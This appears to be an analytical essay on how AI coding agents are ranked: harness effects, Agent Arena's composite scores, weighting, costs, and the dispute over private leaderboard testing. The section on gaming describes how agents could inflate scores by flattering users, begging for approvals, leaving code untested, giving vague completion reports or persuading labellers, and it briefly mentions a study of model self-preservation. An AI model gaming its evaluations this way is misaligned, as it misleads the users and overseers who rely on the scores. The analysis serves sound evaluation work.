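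Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, which kept the variance between models small, and designed their harnesses to be very different. Comparing a weak model with a strong one in two similar harnesses would produce the opposite result. A ratio like 7.8 depends on which models and harnesses the evaluator chose, as well as on how much each matters in general. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is universal.

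HarnessTax and the Shandong study used harnesses that people already rely on for coding. Even a minimal one gives the model a shell, which is enough for a strong model to do most coding work. The gaps are larger when only one of the harnesses is specialised, as with GPT-5's 46% and 12%. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in the specialised harness and 34% in the general-purpose one.

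Limits on time and on context, the text the model receives at each step, also matter. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared a harness that gave the model the full conversation with a version that shortened old tool results as the context filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The difference in success was large when context space was scarce. Short tasks leave little to shorten, so the two versions should behave almost identically on them. That may be one reason *HarnessTax* found so little effect, since it limited runs to 100 turns and its SWE-bench Lite tasks required changes to only one file.

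A time limit can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Arjmandi stopped 81 runs at the limit, and 22 of them had already produced a correct fix. With a harness that finished sooner, the same code would have counted as a success in those 22 runs.

Some apparent effects are probably due to chance. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran one model, Kimi K3, in 12 harness configurations. Codex had the highest success rate, 66.7%, and OpenCode and Hermes had the lowest, 50.0%. Each configuration had 30 of the 360 trials, so the gap is 20 successes against 15. Even if all 12 were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would often differ by that much. The median cost per task ranged from $1.05 to $18.34, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

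A buyer can probably expect a large lead in Agent Arena to hold in another capable coding harness, but a lead of a point or two may not. Long jobs that fill the context are riskier, because the harness determines what stays in it. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares harness configurations across models in realistic workflows, and benchmarks like it may eventually make that risk easier to estimate.

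### Other users and other tasks

Arjmandi found almost no overall difference between the two harnesses with Claude Opus 4.8 because two large differences cancelled out. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the 61 tasks that involved existing projects and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. If it holds up, a set made up mostly of contest tasks would have put Anthropic's harness clearly ahead, even with the same model and harnesses.

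Live rankings can have the same problem because users choose the tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that agent rankings vary with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty. In the example below, model A is better at code and model B at research and documents. The platform's users mostly bring coding tasks, while an accounting firm mostly needs documents.

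| | Code | Research | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, model A | 80% | 60% | 50% | |
| Success rate, model B | 65% | 65% | 70% | |
| Share of tasks on the platform | 50% | 30% | 20% | A 68%, B 66% |
| Share of tasks at the firm | 10% | 30% | 60% | A 56%, B 68% |

Model A leads by 2 points on the platform and trails by 12 at the firm, although each model's success rate in every category is the same in both places. If research stays at 30% of tasks, A leads only when code makes up more than about 44%.

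If the platform publishes scores by category, the firm can fix this part of the problem by multiplying each score by the share of the firm's tasks in that category and adding the results. The total will be less precise because the firm relies most on a category with few sessions. If model A had 1,000 sessions, its margin of error would grow from about 2.9 points to 4.5.

But the firm's documents may not resemble the platform's. A free public site probably attracts students, hobbyists, people curious about new models and people whose employers don't pay for an agent. They may want help with a cover letter or a small website, while an accountant might need the agent to reconcile ten years of invoices in an old company format. Reweighting by category treats the cover letter and the invoices as the same because both count as document work.

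Some work will rarely appear on a public platform. A hospital can't upload patient records, and a law firm shouldn't upload a client's contract. A bank's programmers may need an agent that works inside a private codebase and a locked-down network. People may also avoid submitting jobs where a mistake would do serious damage, such as changing a live database, because they don't know which model they'll get. Reweighting can't correct for tasks that are missing from the platform's data.

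The tasks also determine which failures an evaluator can see. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, where agents mostly look things up, shows that every agent followed the rules in at least 98% of tasks. When Princeton includes τ-bench, where agents can issue refunds and change bookings, compliance falls as low as 67%. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds would learn almost nothing about its main risk from a platform where people mostly ask for reports and web pages.

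Live users also supervise the agent in Agent Mode: they read the results, correct mistakes and decide when the work is done. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish this from automation, where the agent's output takes effect without anyone checking it, and point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. If a company used such an agent to process 10,000 invoices overnight, nobody would be there to correct it. About 1,000 invoices would be wrong, and the company would still have to find them.

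## Combining the signals into one number

A company that leaves an agent to process invoices overnight needs one that makes few mistakes unsupervised. The bakery owner, who checks everything herself, may care more about how well the agent takes corrections. Agent Arena's headline ranking gives both buyers the same number. At launch, Arena scored each signal separately and then averaged the five results. In symbols, the overall score of model $m$ is

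$$A_m = \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_j\,\hat\tau_{m,j},$$

where $\hat\tau_{m,j}$ is the model's net improvement on signal $j$, $J$ is the number of signals and $a_j$ is the weight of signal $j$. The weights add up to 1. With five equal weights, a gain of 5 points on one signal raises the overall score by 1 point. Arena's help page describes this as giving every signal one vote, and adds that the weights may change.

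An average like this makes sense if four things are true. A point has to mean about the same on every signal, each signal has to add information the others lack, and the weights have to reflect what users value. Users also have to accept a loss on one signal in return for a gain on another.

### Three changes in seven weeks

Arena redefined steerability on 30 September 2026 and replaced bash recovery with Bash Reliability on 12 October. Arena still reported net improvement in percentages, but two of the score's five components now measured something different.

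Arena wrote that the October change had shifted many models, but its changelog gives no figures. With equal weights, a model's overall score would move by a fifth as much as the signal, which can still change the order. In Arena's ranking of 13 August, Claude Opus 5 (High) in first place led Claude Opus 5 (Max) in third by 0.24 points, so a relative shift of 1.2 points on one signal would have closed the gap. Ninth and eleventh place were 0.12 points apart, which a relative shift of 0.6 points would have closed.

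The difference between August's and October's scores reflects new models and new user work as well as the new definition. Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated with the new definitions, which would isolate their effect by letting readers compare old and new scores for the same day. Arena's help page, updated on 8 October, still gave the old definition of steerability.

Arena announced the Agent Arena Index on 18 November, along with updated signals and definitions. Its Coding Index of 22 November covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions, and Arena has similar indices for work and chat. It also ranks models individually on task outcome, steering and tool use, and keeps the Alignment Index separate. The Coding Index page lists four signals (Task Completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability) but not their weights. If the weights are equal, each signal now counts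 for 25% instead of 20%.

The new scale is harder to interpret than percentage points. Index scores mostly lie between 1,000 and 1,500, and the Coding Index page doesn't explain what one point represents. Nothing on the page supports reading the scores as ratings from paired votes, although they look similar.

The categories also overlap. When Arena introduced them in August, work covered 69.1% of tasks, chat 39.0% and code 38.8%. These add up to 146.9%, so the average task belonged to about one and a half categories. Averaging the three indices to get an overall score would therefore count some tasks two or three times.

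### Putting different measures on one scale

Confirmed success was a share of tasks, while bash recovery was originally a number of retries. Reporting both in percentage points makes them easy to average, but a one-point change in one isn't necessarily worth the same as a one-point change in the other.

Two metrics can be hard to compare even when both are true percentages. Suppose one model raises its approval rate from 60% to 61%, and another cuts its rate of invented tools from 2% to 1%. Both improve by one percentage point, but the second model has halved its errors. An evaluator could use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, the second improvement is about 17 times as large as the first. The better scale depends on whether a buyer cares about the number of extra good results (percentage points) or the share of remaining errors eliminated (log-odds).

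A signal also has more influence on the ranking when models differ widely on it. Suppose the standard deviation across models (roughly, their typical distance from the average) is 4 points on each of the three user-feedback signals, 10 on bash recovery and 1 on tool hallucination. If the signals are unrelated, bash recovery produces 100/149, or 67%, of the variance in the overall score, so it largely determines the ranking even though all five signals have equal weight.

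The usual remedy is to divide each score by the standard deviation of its signal, so that all signals have the same spread. This can make trivial differences look important. If nearly every model avoids inventing tools, a lead of a tenth of a point on that signal could count as much as a lead of several points on task success.

Dividing by the spread also lets weak models affect the order of strong ones. Suppose five models score +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 on a signal. The standard deviation is 1.4, so a one-point lead equals 0.7 standard deviations. If a sixth model scores −20, the standard deviation rises to 7.6 and the same lead equals only 0.13. The signal then has much less effect on which of the first five models ranks highest overall.

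Agent Arena's launch chart had outliers of this sort, with Gemini 3 Flash at −9.2%, Gemma 4 31B at −14.6% and Grok 4.3 at −25.1%. Arena's plain average at least avoided this problem, because adding a new model shifted all the older scores equally.

### Counting the same feedback twice

Confirmed success and praise vs. complaint both record how one user felt about one piece of work, and together they made up 40% of the launch score. If an agent's friendly manner adds 5 points to each, its overall score rises by 2 points, while a 5-point improvement in bash recovery raises it by only 1 point.

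The revised steerability signal increases the overlap. It appears to reward responses that users don't object to, so a user's satisfaction or displeasure can now help or hurt an agent on three signals. If the bakery owner writes "you misread the price list, and now the page is broken" and clicks disapprove, a single misread file could produce a correction, a complaint and a failed task.

Averaging two signals that measure the same thing reduces chance error, but the reduction is smaller when their errors are correlated. If the signals are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging multiplies the margin of error by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. The margin shrinks by 29% when the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5% when the correlation is 0.8, which is plausible if the same person supplies both signals.

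A correlation between signals doesn't prove that they duplicate each other. Strong models may earn more approvals and write fewer bad commands because they are better at both. A more useful test is whether adding a signal to the others improves predictions of something else buyers care about, such as whether an expert would accept the work. If praise adds nothing to the prediction beyond confirmed success, Arena could merge the two.

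### How weights can change the winner

Suppose models P and Q have the following net improvements.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | +6 | +1 |
| Praise vs. complaint | +5 | +1 |
| Steerability | +1 | +1 |
| Bash recovery | −4 | +2 |
| Tool hallucination | −3 | +2 |
| **Plain average** | **1.0** | **1.4** |
| **Average with success counted double** | **1.83** | **1.33** |
| **Average without tool hallucination** | **2.0** | **1.25** |
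| **Average with success and praise merged** | **−0.1** | **1.5** |

Users like P's work more, but P makes more technical mistakes. Q leads when all the signals are weighted equally. P overtakes Q once confirmed success counts more than 1.4 times as much as each other signal, which means raising confirmed success from 20% of the total weight to just 26%. If all possible sets of weights were equally likely, P would lead about 43% of the time.

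Retiring a signal can have the same effect, because it gives that signal a weight of zero. Dropping tool hallucination puts P ahead, although neither model has changed. Merging the two approval signals instead extends Q's lead.

The choice of weights can't reverse the order of two models when one is at least as good as the other on every signal. The choice also matters less when the signals mostly agree, which is the best defence of a simple average. The Coding Index gives this defence some support. Twelve models are in the top 15 on both the index and Task Completion, and the two orders have a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. Some of this agreement is automatic, since Task Completion is part of the index.

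A buyer can derive weights by putting a price on each outcome. Suppose a finished task is worth $30 to a company, a correction costs it $3 in staff time and a destructive mistake costs $2,000. Agent A finishes 85% of tasks, needs 0.5 corrections per task and makes a destructive mistake in 0.5% of tasks. Agent B finishes 80%, needs 0.8 corrections and makes a destructive mistake in 0.1%. On average, a task is worth

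$$0.85\times30 - 0.5\times3 - 0.005\times2000 = \$14.00$$

with A and $19.60 with B. If the bakery owner has a backup and puts the cost of a destructive mistake at $100, A comes out ahead by $23.50 to $21.50. Both buyers have chosen correctly, so no single set of weights could serve them both.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes six industry indices from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. The indices cover fields such as law and finance, and each weights skills by how often the industry uses them. Claude Fable 5 came first in all six, but the order below the top models changed considerably between industries. Frequency is a rough guide to importance, because a rare task can matter more than a common one. An accountant may file a client's tax return only once a year, but a mistake in it can do far more harm than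 a clumsy email.

### When a gain hides a loss

If an evaluator included unauthorised deletions in a plain average, one more approval per hundred tasks would offset one more deleted customer list. Few users would accept that trade-off. Arena's separate Alignment Index prevents it, but a buyer who reads only the Coding Index won't see the deletions.

Offsetting also happens in composites of fixed benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, with 61 points. Yet its hallucination rate, which here measures false answers rather than invented tools, had risen by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure. Its overall score on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual accuracy, was still 7 points higher than its predecessor Claude Opus 4.8's, so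 the loss was hard to see even within one test.

Setting a minimum standard prevents this kind of trade-off. The company with the invoices could exclude any agent that makes destructive mistakes in more than 0.1% of tasks, then rank the rest by success. The limit has to apply to the actual failure rate rather than to net improvement, which changes whenever the baseline pool does.

Thresholds work badly when failures are too rare to measure precisely. In 3,000 sessions, a limit of 0.1% allows three failures. An agent with a true rate of 0.2% would still pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.05% would fail about 7% of the time. The company could ask for stronger evidence before it accepts an agent, but it would then reject more good agents because they have too few sessions.

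Arena's factuality ranking for chat uses a compromise. Arena expects the default weight of 25% to keep both models with poor factuality and accurate but unhelpful models from reaching the top. The weight makes these outcomes less likely but, unlike a threshold, does not rule them out.

### What Claude Fable 5.2's lead rests on

The Coding Index shows how far an aggregate can diverge from one of its parts.

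| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 h |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26.4 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | N/A |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 | 13.2 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 | 9.1 min |
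| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 | 17.1 min |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but trails Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 8 points on Task Completion. It must therefore beat Sonnet 5.5 on at least one of the other three signals, whatever their weights. Suppose the index is a weighted average of signals on the same scale, and Task Completion has weight $c$. Fable 5.2's average lead over Sonnet 5.5 on the other signals is then

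$$g = \frac{158 + 8c}{1-c}.$$

With equal weights, $c$ is 0.25 and the lead averages 213 points across the three signals. If the whole lead came from one signal, Fable 5.2 would have to be 640 points ahead on it, almost the full width of Arena's chart of index scores (800 to 1,500). More likely, Fable 5.2 leads on several signals, or Arena weights them unequally or stretches the scale after combining them.

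The other signals also raise Fable 5.2's score by an unusual amount. Its index score is 149 points above its Task Completion score. For the other eleven models in both top 15s, the difference ranges from −19 to +46.

The value of the lead depends on which signals produce it. A lead on steerability would mean that users correct Fable 5.2 less often, which saves them time. A lead on praise would mean that they enjoy working with it, or that its work is better in ways that Task Completion doesn't capture. A lead on Bash Reliability would matter less to most buyers, because the main effect of a failed command is the extra time and tokens the agent needs to fix it. The cost and time columns already include those, so anyone who weighs the index against cost counts them twice.

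### Cost and time per task

Arena reports the median cost of a task over the previous 14 days but leaves cost out of the index. The figures come from actual use, so they can differ greatly from what list prices suggest. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the AI blogger thezvi, describes Fable 5.2 as considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet Fable 5.2's median cost per coding task was $33.11, nearly twice Fable 5.1's $16.98. At Fable 5.2's list prices, $33.11 would pay for about 4.1 million input tokens or 830,000 output tokens.

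At launch, Arena also noticed that some models with low prices were expensive in practice because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted. Users may also give a stronger model more ambitious follow-up work, in which case part of the extra cost pays for a bigger result.

A cost frontier combines price and quality without weighting them. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both cheaper and at least as good. The Coding Index frontier has 15 models, from GPT-6 Luna (Low) with 1,034 points at $0.01 a task to Fable 5.2. The extra cost of moving from one model to the next varies greatly.

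| Step up the frontier | Extra cost per task | Extra index points | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) to Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | $2.38 | 36 | $0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) to Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | $3.83 | 2 | $1.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) to Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | $0.22 | 51 | less than $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) to Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | $24.51 | 107 | $0.23 |

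Sonnet 5.5 is on this frontier, but Opus 5.5 is probably worth the extra 22 cents to anyone willing to pay for Sonnet 5.5. If the chart used Task Completion instead, neither Opus 5.5 nor Fable 5.2 would be on the frontier, because Sonnet 5.5 is cheaper than both and does better on that signal. A cost frontier therefore has the same weakness as the quality score it uses.

Arena describes Gemini 4 Carbon as offering near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price. It actually costs about a fifteenth as much as Fable 5.2. It trails Fable 5.2 by 45 points on Task Completion, which fits the claim of near-frontier performance, but by 196 points on the index, which is more than the gap between second place and fifteenth.

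A buyer could make almost four attempts with Sonnet 5.5 for the price of one with Fable 5.2, and keep the best result. This works for logos, where the buyer can see which one she likes, but less well for code that takes an hour to review. Thezvi thinks Fable 5.2 is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks but isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. A median over all coding tasks can't be used to test this claim, because it combines hard and easy tasks.

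More computing effort doesn't always improve results either. In August, Claude Opus 5 cost $3.31 a task at its Max setting and $1.78 at High, but scored slightly lower at Max. The Decoder reports a similar result from Vals.ai, another evaluator, on whose programming benchmark the model scored 89.8% at High and 88.4% at Max. Vals.ai found that solutions produced at the highest settings tended to be more complex and to contain errors more often.

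A median can also hide the expensive tasks that account for much of a company's bill. If 90 tasks cost $1 each and 10 cost $50 each, the median is $1 but the average is $5.90. Arena's August leaderboard let readers switch to the 95th percentile, which is a better guide to the risk of a very large bill.

Time needs separate treatment because it matters only when someone is waiting. Fable 5.2 takes about 34 minutes longer than Opus 5.5 (Max) on the median task. The delay adds about $17 to the extra $24.51 if an employee whose time costs $30 an hour has to wait, but nothing if the agent works overnight.

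### Separate scores and benchmark averages

Arena (2026) added categories and costs in August and wrote that a single agent leaderboard based only on performance "is no longer sufficient". Publishing a separate score for each signal avoids having to choose weights. It would show that P pleases users but makes technical mistakes, while Q is slightly above average on every signal. But a buyer still has to choose between them, and with 69 models and four signals she has 276 scores to compare. Separate scores are most useful after an overall score or a threshold has reduced the list to a few candidates.

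Fixed benchmarks make part of the averaging easier because the evaluator can choose tests with the same unit. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 방법론* (methodology) describes an equal-weight average of three benchmarks, which cover long software projects (113 tasks), work in a terminal (66) and questions about a code repository (124). An agent attempts each task three times, and each benchmark's score is the share of attempts that pass.

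A point on any of these benchmarks means one more pass per hundred attempts, and no user's mood affects two of them at once. The weights are still a choice. Each terminal task counts almost twice as much as a repository question because the terminal benchmark has the fewest tasks. Repository questions make up a third of the index, so a programmer who uses it to choose an agent is judging partly on that skill, even if she never asks an agent to explain a repository. Artificial Analysis also publishes the three results separately, so she can ignore the one she doesn't need.

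### Letting correlations choose the weights

Factor analysis estimates weights from the data. It assumes that a hidden quality explains why models that score well on one signal tend to score well on others. In the simplest version,

$$x_{m,j} = \lambda_j\, g_m + e_{m,j},$$

where $x_{m,j}$ is model $m$'s standardised score on signal $j$, $g_m$ is its level of the hidden quality, and $e_{m,j}$ is whatever that quality doesn't explain. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how closely the signal follows the hidden quality.

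Suppose that, across models, confirmed success correlates at 0.72 with praise and 0.36 with Bash Reliability, and praise correlates at 0.32 with Bash Reliability. Each correlation is the product of the two signals' loadings on the hidden quality, so the loadings are 0.9 for success, 0.8 for praise and 0.4 for Bash Reliability. The most precise estimate of the hidden quality weights each signal in proportion to $\lambda_j/(1-\lambda_j^2)$, where $\lambda_j$ is the signal's loading. The weights are therefore 64% for success, 30% for praise and 6% for Bash Reliability.

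This makes the double counting worse. Success and praise get 94% of the weight because they agree, and they may agree only because the same user supplied both. The hidden quality could be just user satisfaction. A signal that measures something different gets little weight, even if a buyer cares about it most.

*Pressure Reveals Character* uses this method to derive a general factor of alignment, which it compares to *g*, the general factor in research on human intelligence. Self-preservation was the main exception, because models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on general alignment. A plain average would have partly cancelled out these opposite tendencies, so the analysis helped identify a behaviour that evaluators should report separately. But 24 models are a small sample for this method, especially if several come from the same company and share training methods.

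Statistical models can also help with a moving baseline. Artificial Analysis uses item response theory in its Progress Index to put models released years apart on one scale. This method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model that passes hard tests gets credit for their difficulty. A live version would need some repeated tasks or models to link one period to the next. It would also assume a common ability behind the scores, so P's popularity and Q's technical reliability would still be combined into one number.

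### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error on an average depends on how strongly the errors in its signals are correlated. Suppose each of five signals has a margin of ±2 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on their average is ±0.9. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the margin is ±1.5, and with perfect correlation it stays at ±2. Arena's signals often come from the same sessions, so treating them as independent would make the margin too small. An evaluator can avoid this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole sessions and recalculating every signal and the average each time.

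A signal with little data can also cause most of the uncertainty in the overall score. If four signals have a margin of ±1 and the fifth has ±8, and the errors are independent, their average has a margin of about ±1.6, and the fifth signal accounts for 94% of its variance. Giving that signal less weight would make the overall score more precise, but it would also change what the score measures.

Even a correct interval describes only chance variation under current conditions. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 was at +16.58% on 7 July. By 13 August, Claude Fable 5 (High), apparently the same entry, was at +12.01%. Over the same period, GPT 5.5 (xHigh) rose from +8.66% to +8.90% and GLM 5.2 from +6.62% to +6.74%. Newer competitors would have lowered all three scores equally, so Fable 5's fall needs a different explanation, as did part of GPT 5.5 (High)'s fall. An interval calculated in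 July would account for Fable 5's fall only if it was due to chance.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the weights and definitions. If each signal could count for anywhere between 10% and 40% of the total, P could finish anywhere from 2.1 points ahead of Q to 3.0 points behind. That range assumes perfectly measured signals, so more sessions would not narrow it. Arena could recalculate the ranking under many reasonable sets of weights, with both the old and the new signal definitions, and publish each model's highest and lowest ranks.

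## Gaming, funding and access to the data

Publishing the weights and definitions behind a ranking lets readers test it but also shows developers what to train for. A high rank is good advertising, so developers have a reason to raise their score in the easiest way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

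### Higher scores without better work

Each signal has a shortcut that training could find.

| Signal | What training could encourage | Why the score would rise |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Asking for approval when the user seems pleased | More satisfied users click, while unhappy ones stay silent |
| Praise vs. complaint | Flattery and a confident tone | Users compliment the agent's manner or hesitate to complain |
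| Steerability | Giving in to every correction, right or wrong | Users accept the next response |
| Bash Reliability | Leaving code untested | A command that never runs can't fail |
| Tool hallucination | Making fewer tool calls | The agent has fewer chances to name a missing tool |
| Deceptive completion | Vague reports that never claim the task is finished | The labeller finds no false claim |

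Even if the developer doesn't intend any of this, a model may learn to ask for approvals if training rewards whatever earns them. In the earlier example of users who never click, model B succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks but had a recorded success rate of only 43%, because few of its satisfied users clicked approve. If it learns to write "Happy with this? Please click approve" whenever a user sounds pleased, and half of the satisfied users now click, the recorded rate rises to 30 out of 50, or 60%, even though the model's work is the same as before.

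An agent can also improve its score by attempting less. If a bakery owner asks for an order form that takes card payments, one agent might build all of it and test it with ten commands, two of which fail. Another might leave out the payments, test nothing and run four simple commands that all work. The first agent's failure rate is 20% and the second's is 0%, and the owner may approve both forms if she doesn't try a card payment.

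Random assignment doesn't protect against flattery, because flattery's effect on users is a real effect of the model. Using several signals helps a little, since an agent that begs for approval may annoy people into complaining, but flattery can still raise all three user-feedback signals. Where a signal depends on a labeller, an agent could also persuade the labeller. For example, it could learn to write "this may fail, which is expected" before every risky command.

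These effects are all plausible, but the available evidence comes from chat and images, not from Agent Arena's signals. In October 2026, Arena reported training image models on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image ranking. Training on a platform's preferences can therefore raise a model's rank there, though this may not be gaming, because the images may simply have improved.

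Singh and colleagues came closer to showing a gain that doesn't transfer to other tasks. They trained a language model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Surge AI, which runs a rival human evaluation business, writes that Meta tuned one version to dominate the leaderboard, and that this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure depends on its own staff's judgement, and the company benefits if people trust crowdsourced votes less.

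### The dispute over private testing

Maverick was also central to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared in April 2025. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models.

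Their main finding was that developers could privately test unreleased models under anonymous names, see the scores and publish only the version they liked best. The team counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

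Picking the best of many variants raises the expected score because some variants score higher by luck and others appeal more to voters. To measure the luck, the team entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The team then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

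The paper also reports simulations of the gain, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena showed some developers' models more often than others. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. More appearances give a developer more user prompts to learn from. The team also found that 205 models had nearly stopped appearing without notice from Arena, which officially listed only 47 as retired.

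Arena's *Our Response* disputes much of this. Arena points out that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, so its results are not evidence about the real leaderboard. Arena estimates that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that fresh votes then shrink the advantage towards zero. It also notes that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error.

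Arena is right about the margins, but the researchers were pointing out that a developer can keep the luckier score. The other pair's 38-point gap is probably not due to chance, since it exceeds its margin of roughly 34 points.

A real preference will also persist however many new votes are collected. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Private testing helps users if a variant wins because it is more accurate, but if voters prefer it for its emojis, collecting more votes will not correct for that.

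Arena responded to criticism of unequal access by saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as laboratories such as xAI and OpenAI. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the policy hadn't made this clear. Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, to give users a better experience.

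One disagreement was mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena disputed a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the leaderboard's data, saying the true share was 40.9%. In the paper, fully open-source models have 8.9% and models with downloadable weights have another 29.7%. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language model, so the gain there didn't prove a gain on the live leaderboard. The objection was fair in 2025, but Arena's image experiment has since shown that training on its votes can raise a model's live rank.

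The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's first, shorter reply on social media. He thought it did not address companies' incentive to enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw the weaker ones, which also hides how often their attempts fail.

### The rules in October 2026

By late October 2026, Arena had adopted some of the paper's five recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

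| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the scores of unreleased models only to their developers, who may withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportion | Arena may retire models, with no quota for either group |
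| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Publicly available models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

Other rules deal with lucky scores and with differences between the tested and released models. If a model was tested anonymously, its score is labelled preliminary until it collects enough new votes after release. Arena had originally proposed this label only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the result. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

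Arena has kept changing its policy. The 30 April 2026 version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed developers to choose a system prompt for their public models. The later version omits that option and extends the sampling rules to Agent Mode.

### What carries over to Agent Arena

Selective publication would inflate scores on Agent Arena much as it does with votes. Suppose a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants. On average, the highest score will be too high by about two standard errors, which is roughly the margin of error that Arena reports. For a signal with a 70% success rate and 1,000 sessions per variant, the overestimate is 2.8 percentage points. If the developer publishes the winner and Arena adds 10,000 new sessions to the first 1,000, the overestimate falls to about a quarter of a point. New sessions wouldn't remove an advantage that a variant gains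 by flattering users.

Unequal sampling does less direct harm because Arena's weights correct for it. A model with more sessions gets a narrower margin of error, not a higher expected score. Retiring models is also less of a problem in Agent Arena than in paired votes, because it shifts the baseline equally for all models. In paired votes, it can leave some models with too few opponents in common.

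Access to data may matter more than before, because a long agent session reveals far more about how people work than a chat of one or two turns. A developer that serves its own model receives the user's messages and the tool results, because the model needs them to continue. Arena also shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. This could produce better agents, or agents that have learned what pleases Arena's users. Comparing the same models on a separate set of tasks would help show which has happened.

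### A referee with customers

Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that analyses how models perform with its users. In 2026, the company, then called LMArena, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it worked with (LMArena, 2026). Roof and Drew also name Microsoft in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

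| Date | New funding | Reported valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) attributes the first valuation to unnamed sources. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round. The Next Web (2026) cautions that the $100 million isn't recurring revenue in the usual sense, because customers pay for what they use. Sacra, an investment research firm, infers from the rapid growth that a few large customers provided most of the early revenue. If so, losing one laboratory as a customer could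 hurt revenue.

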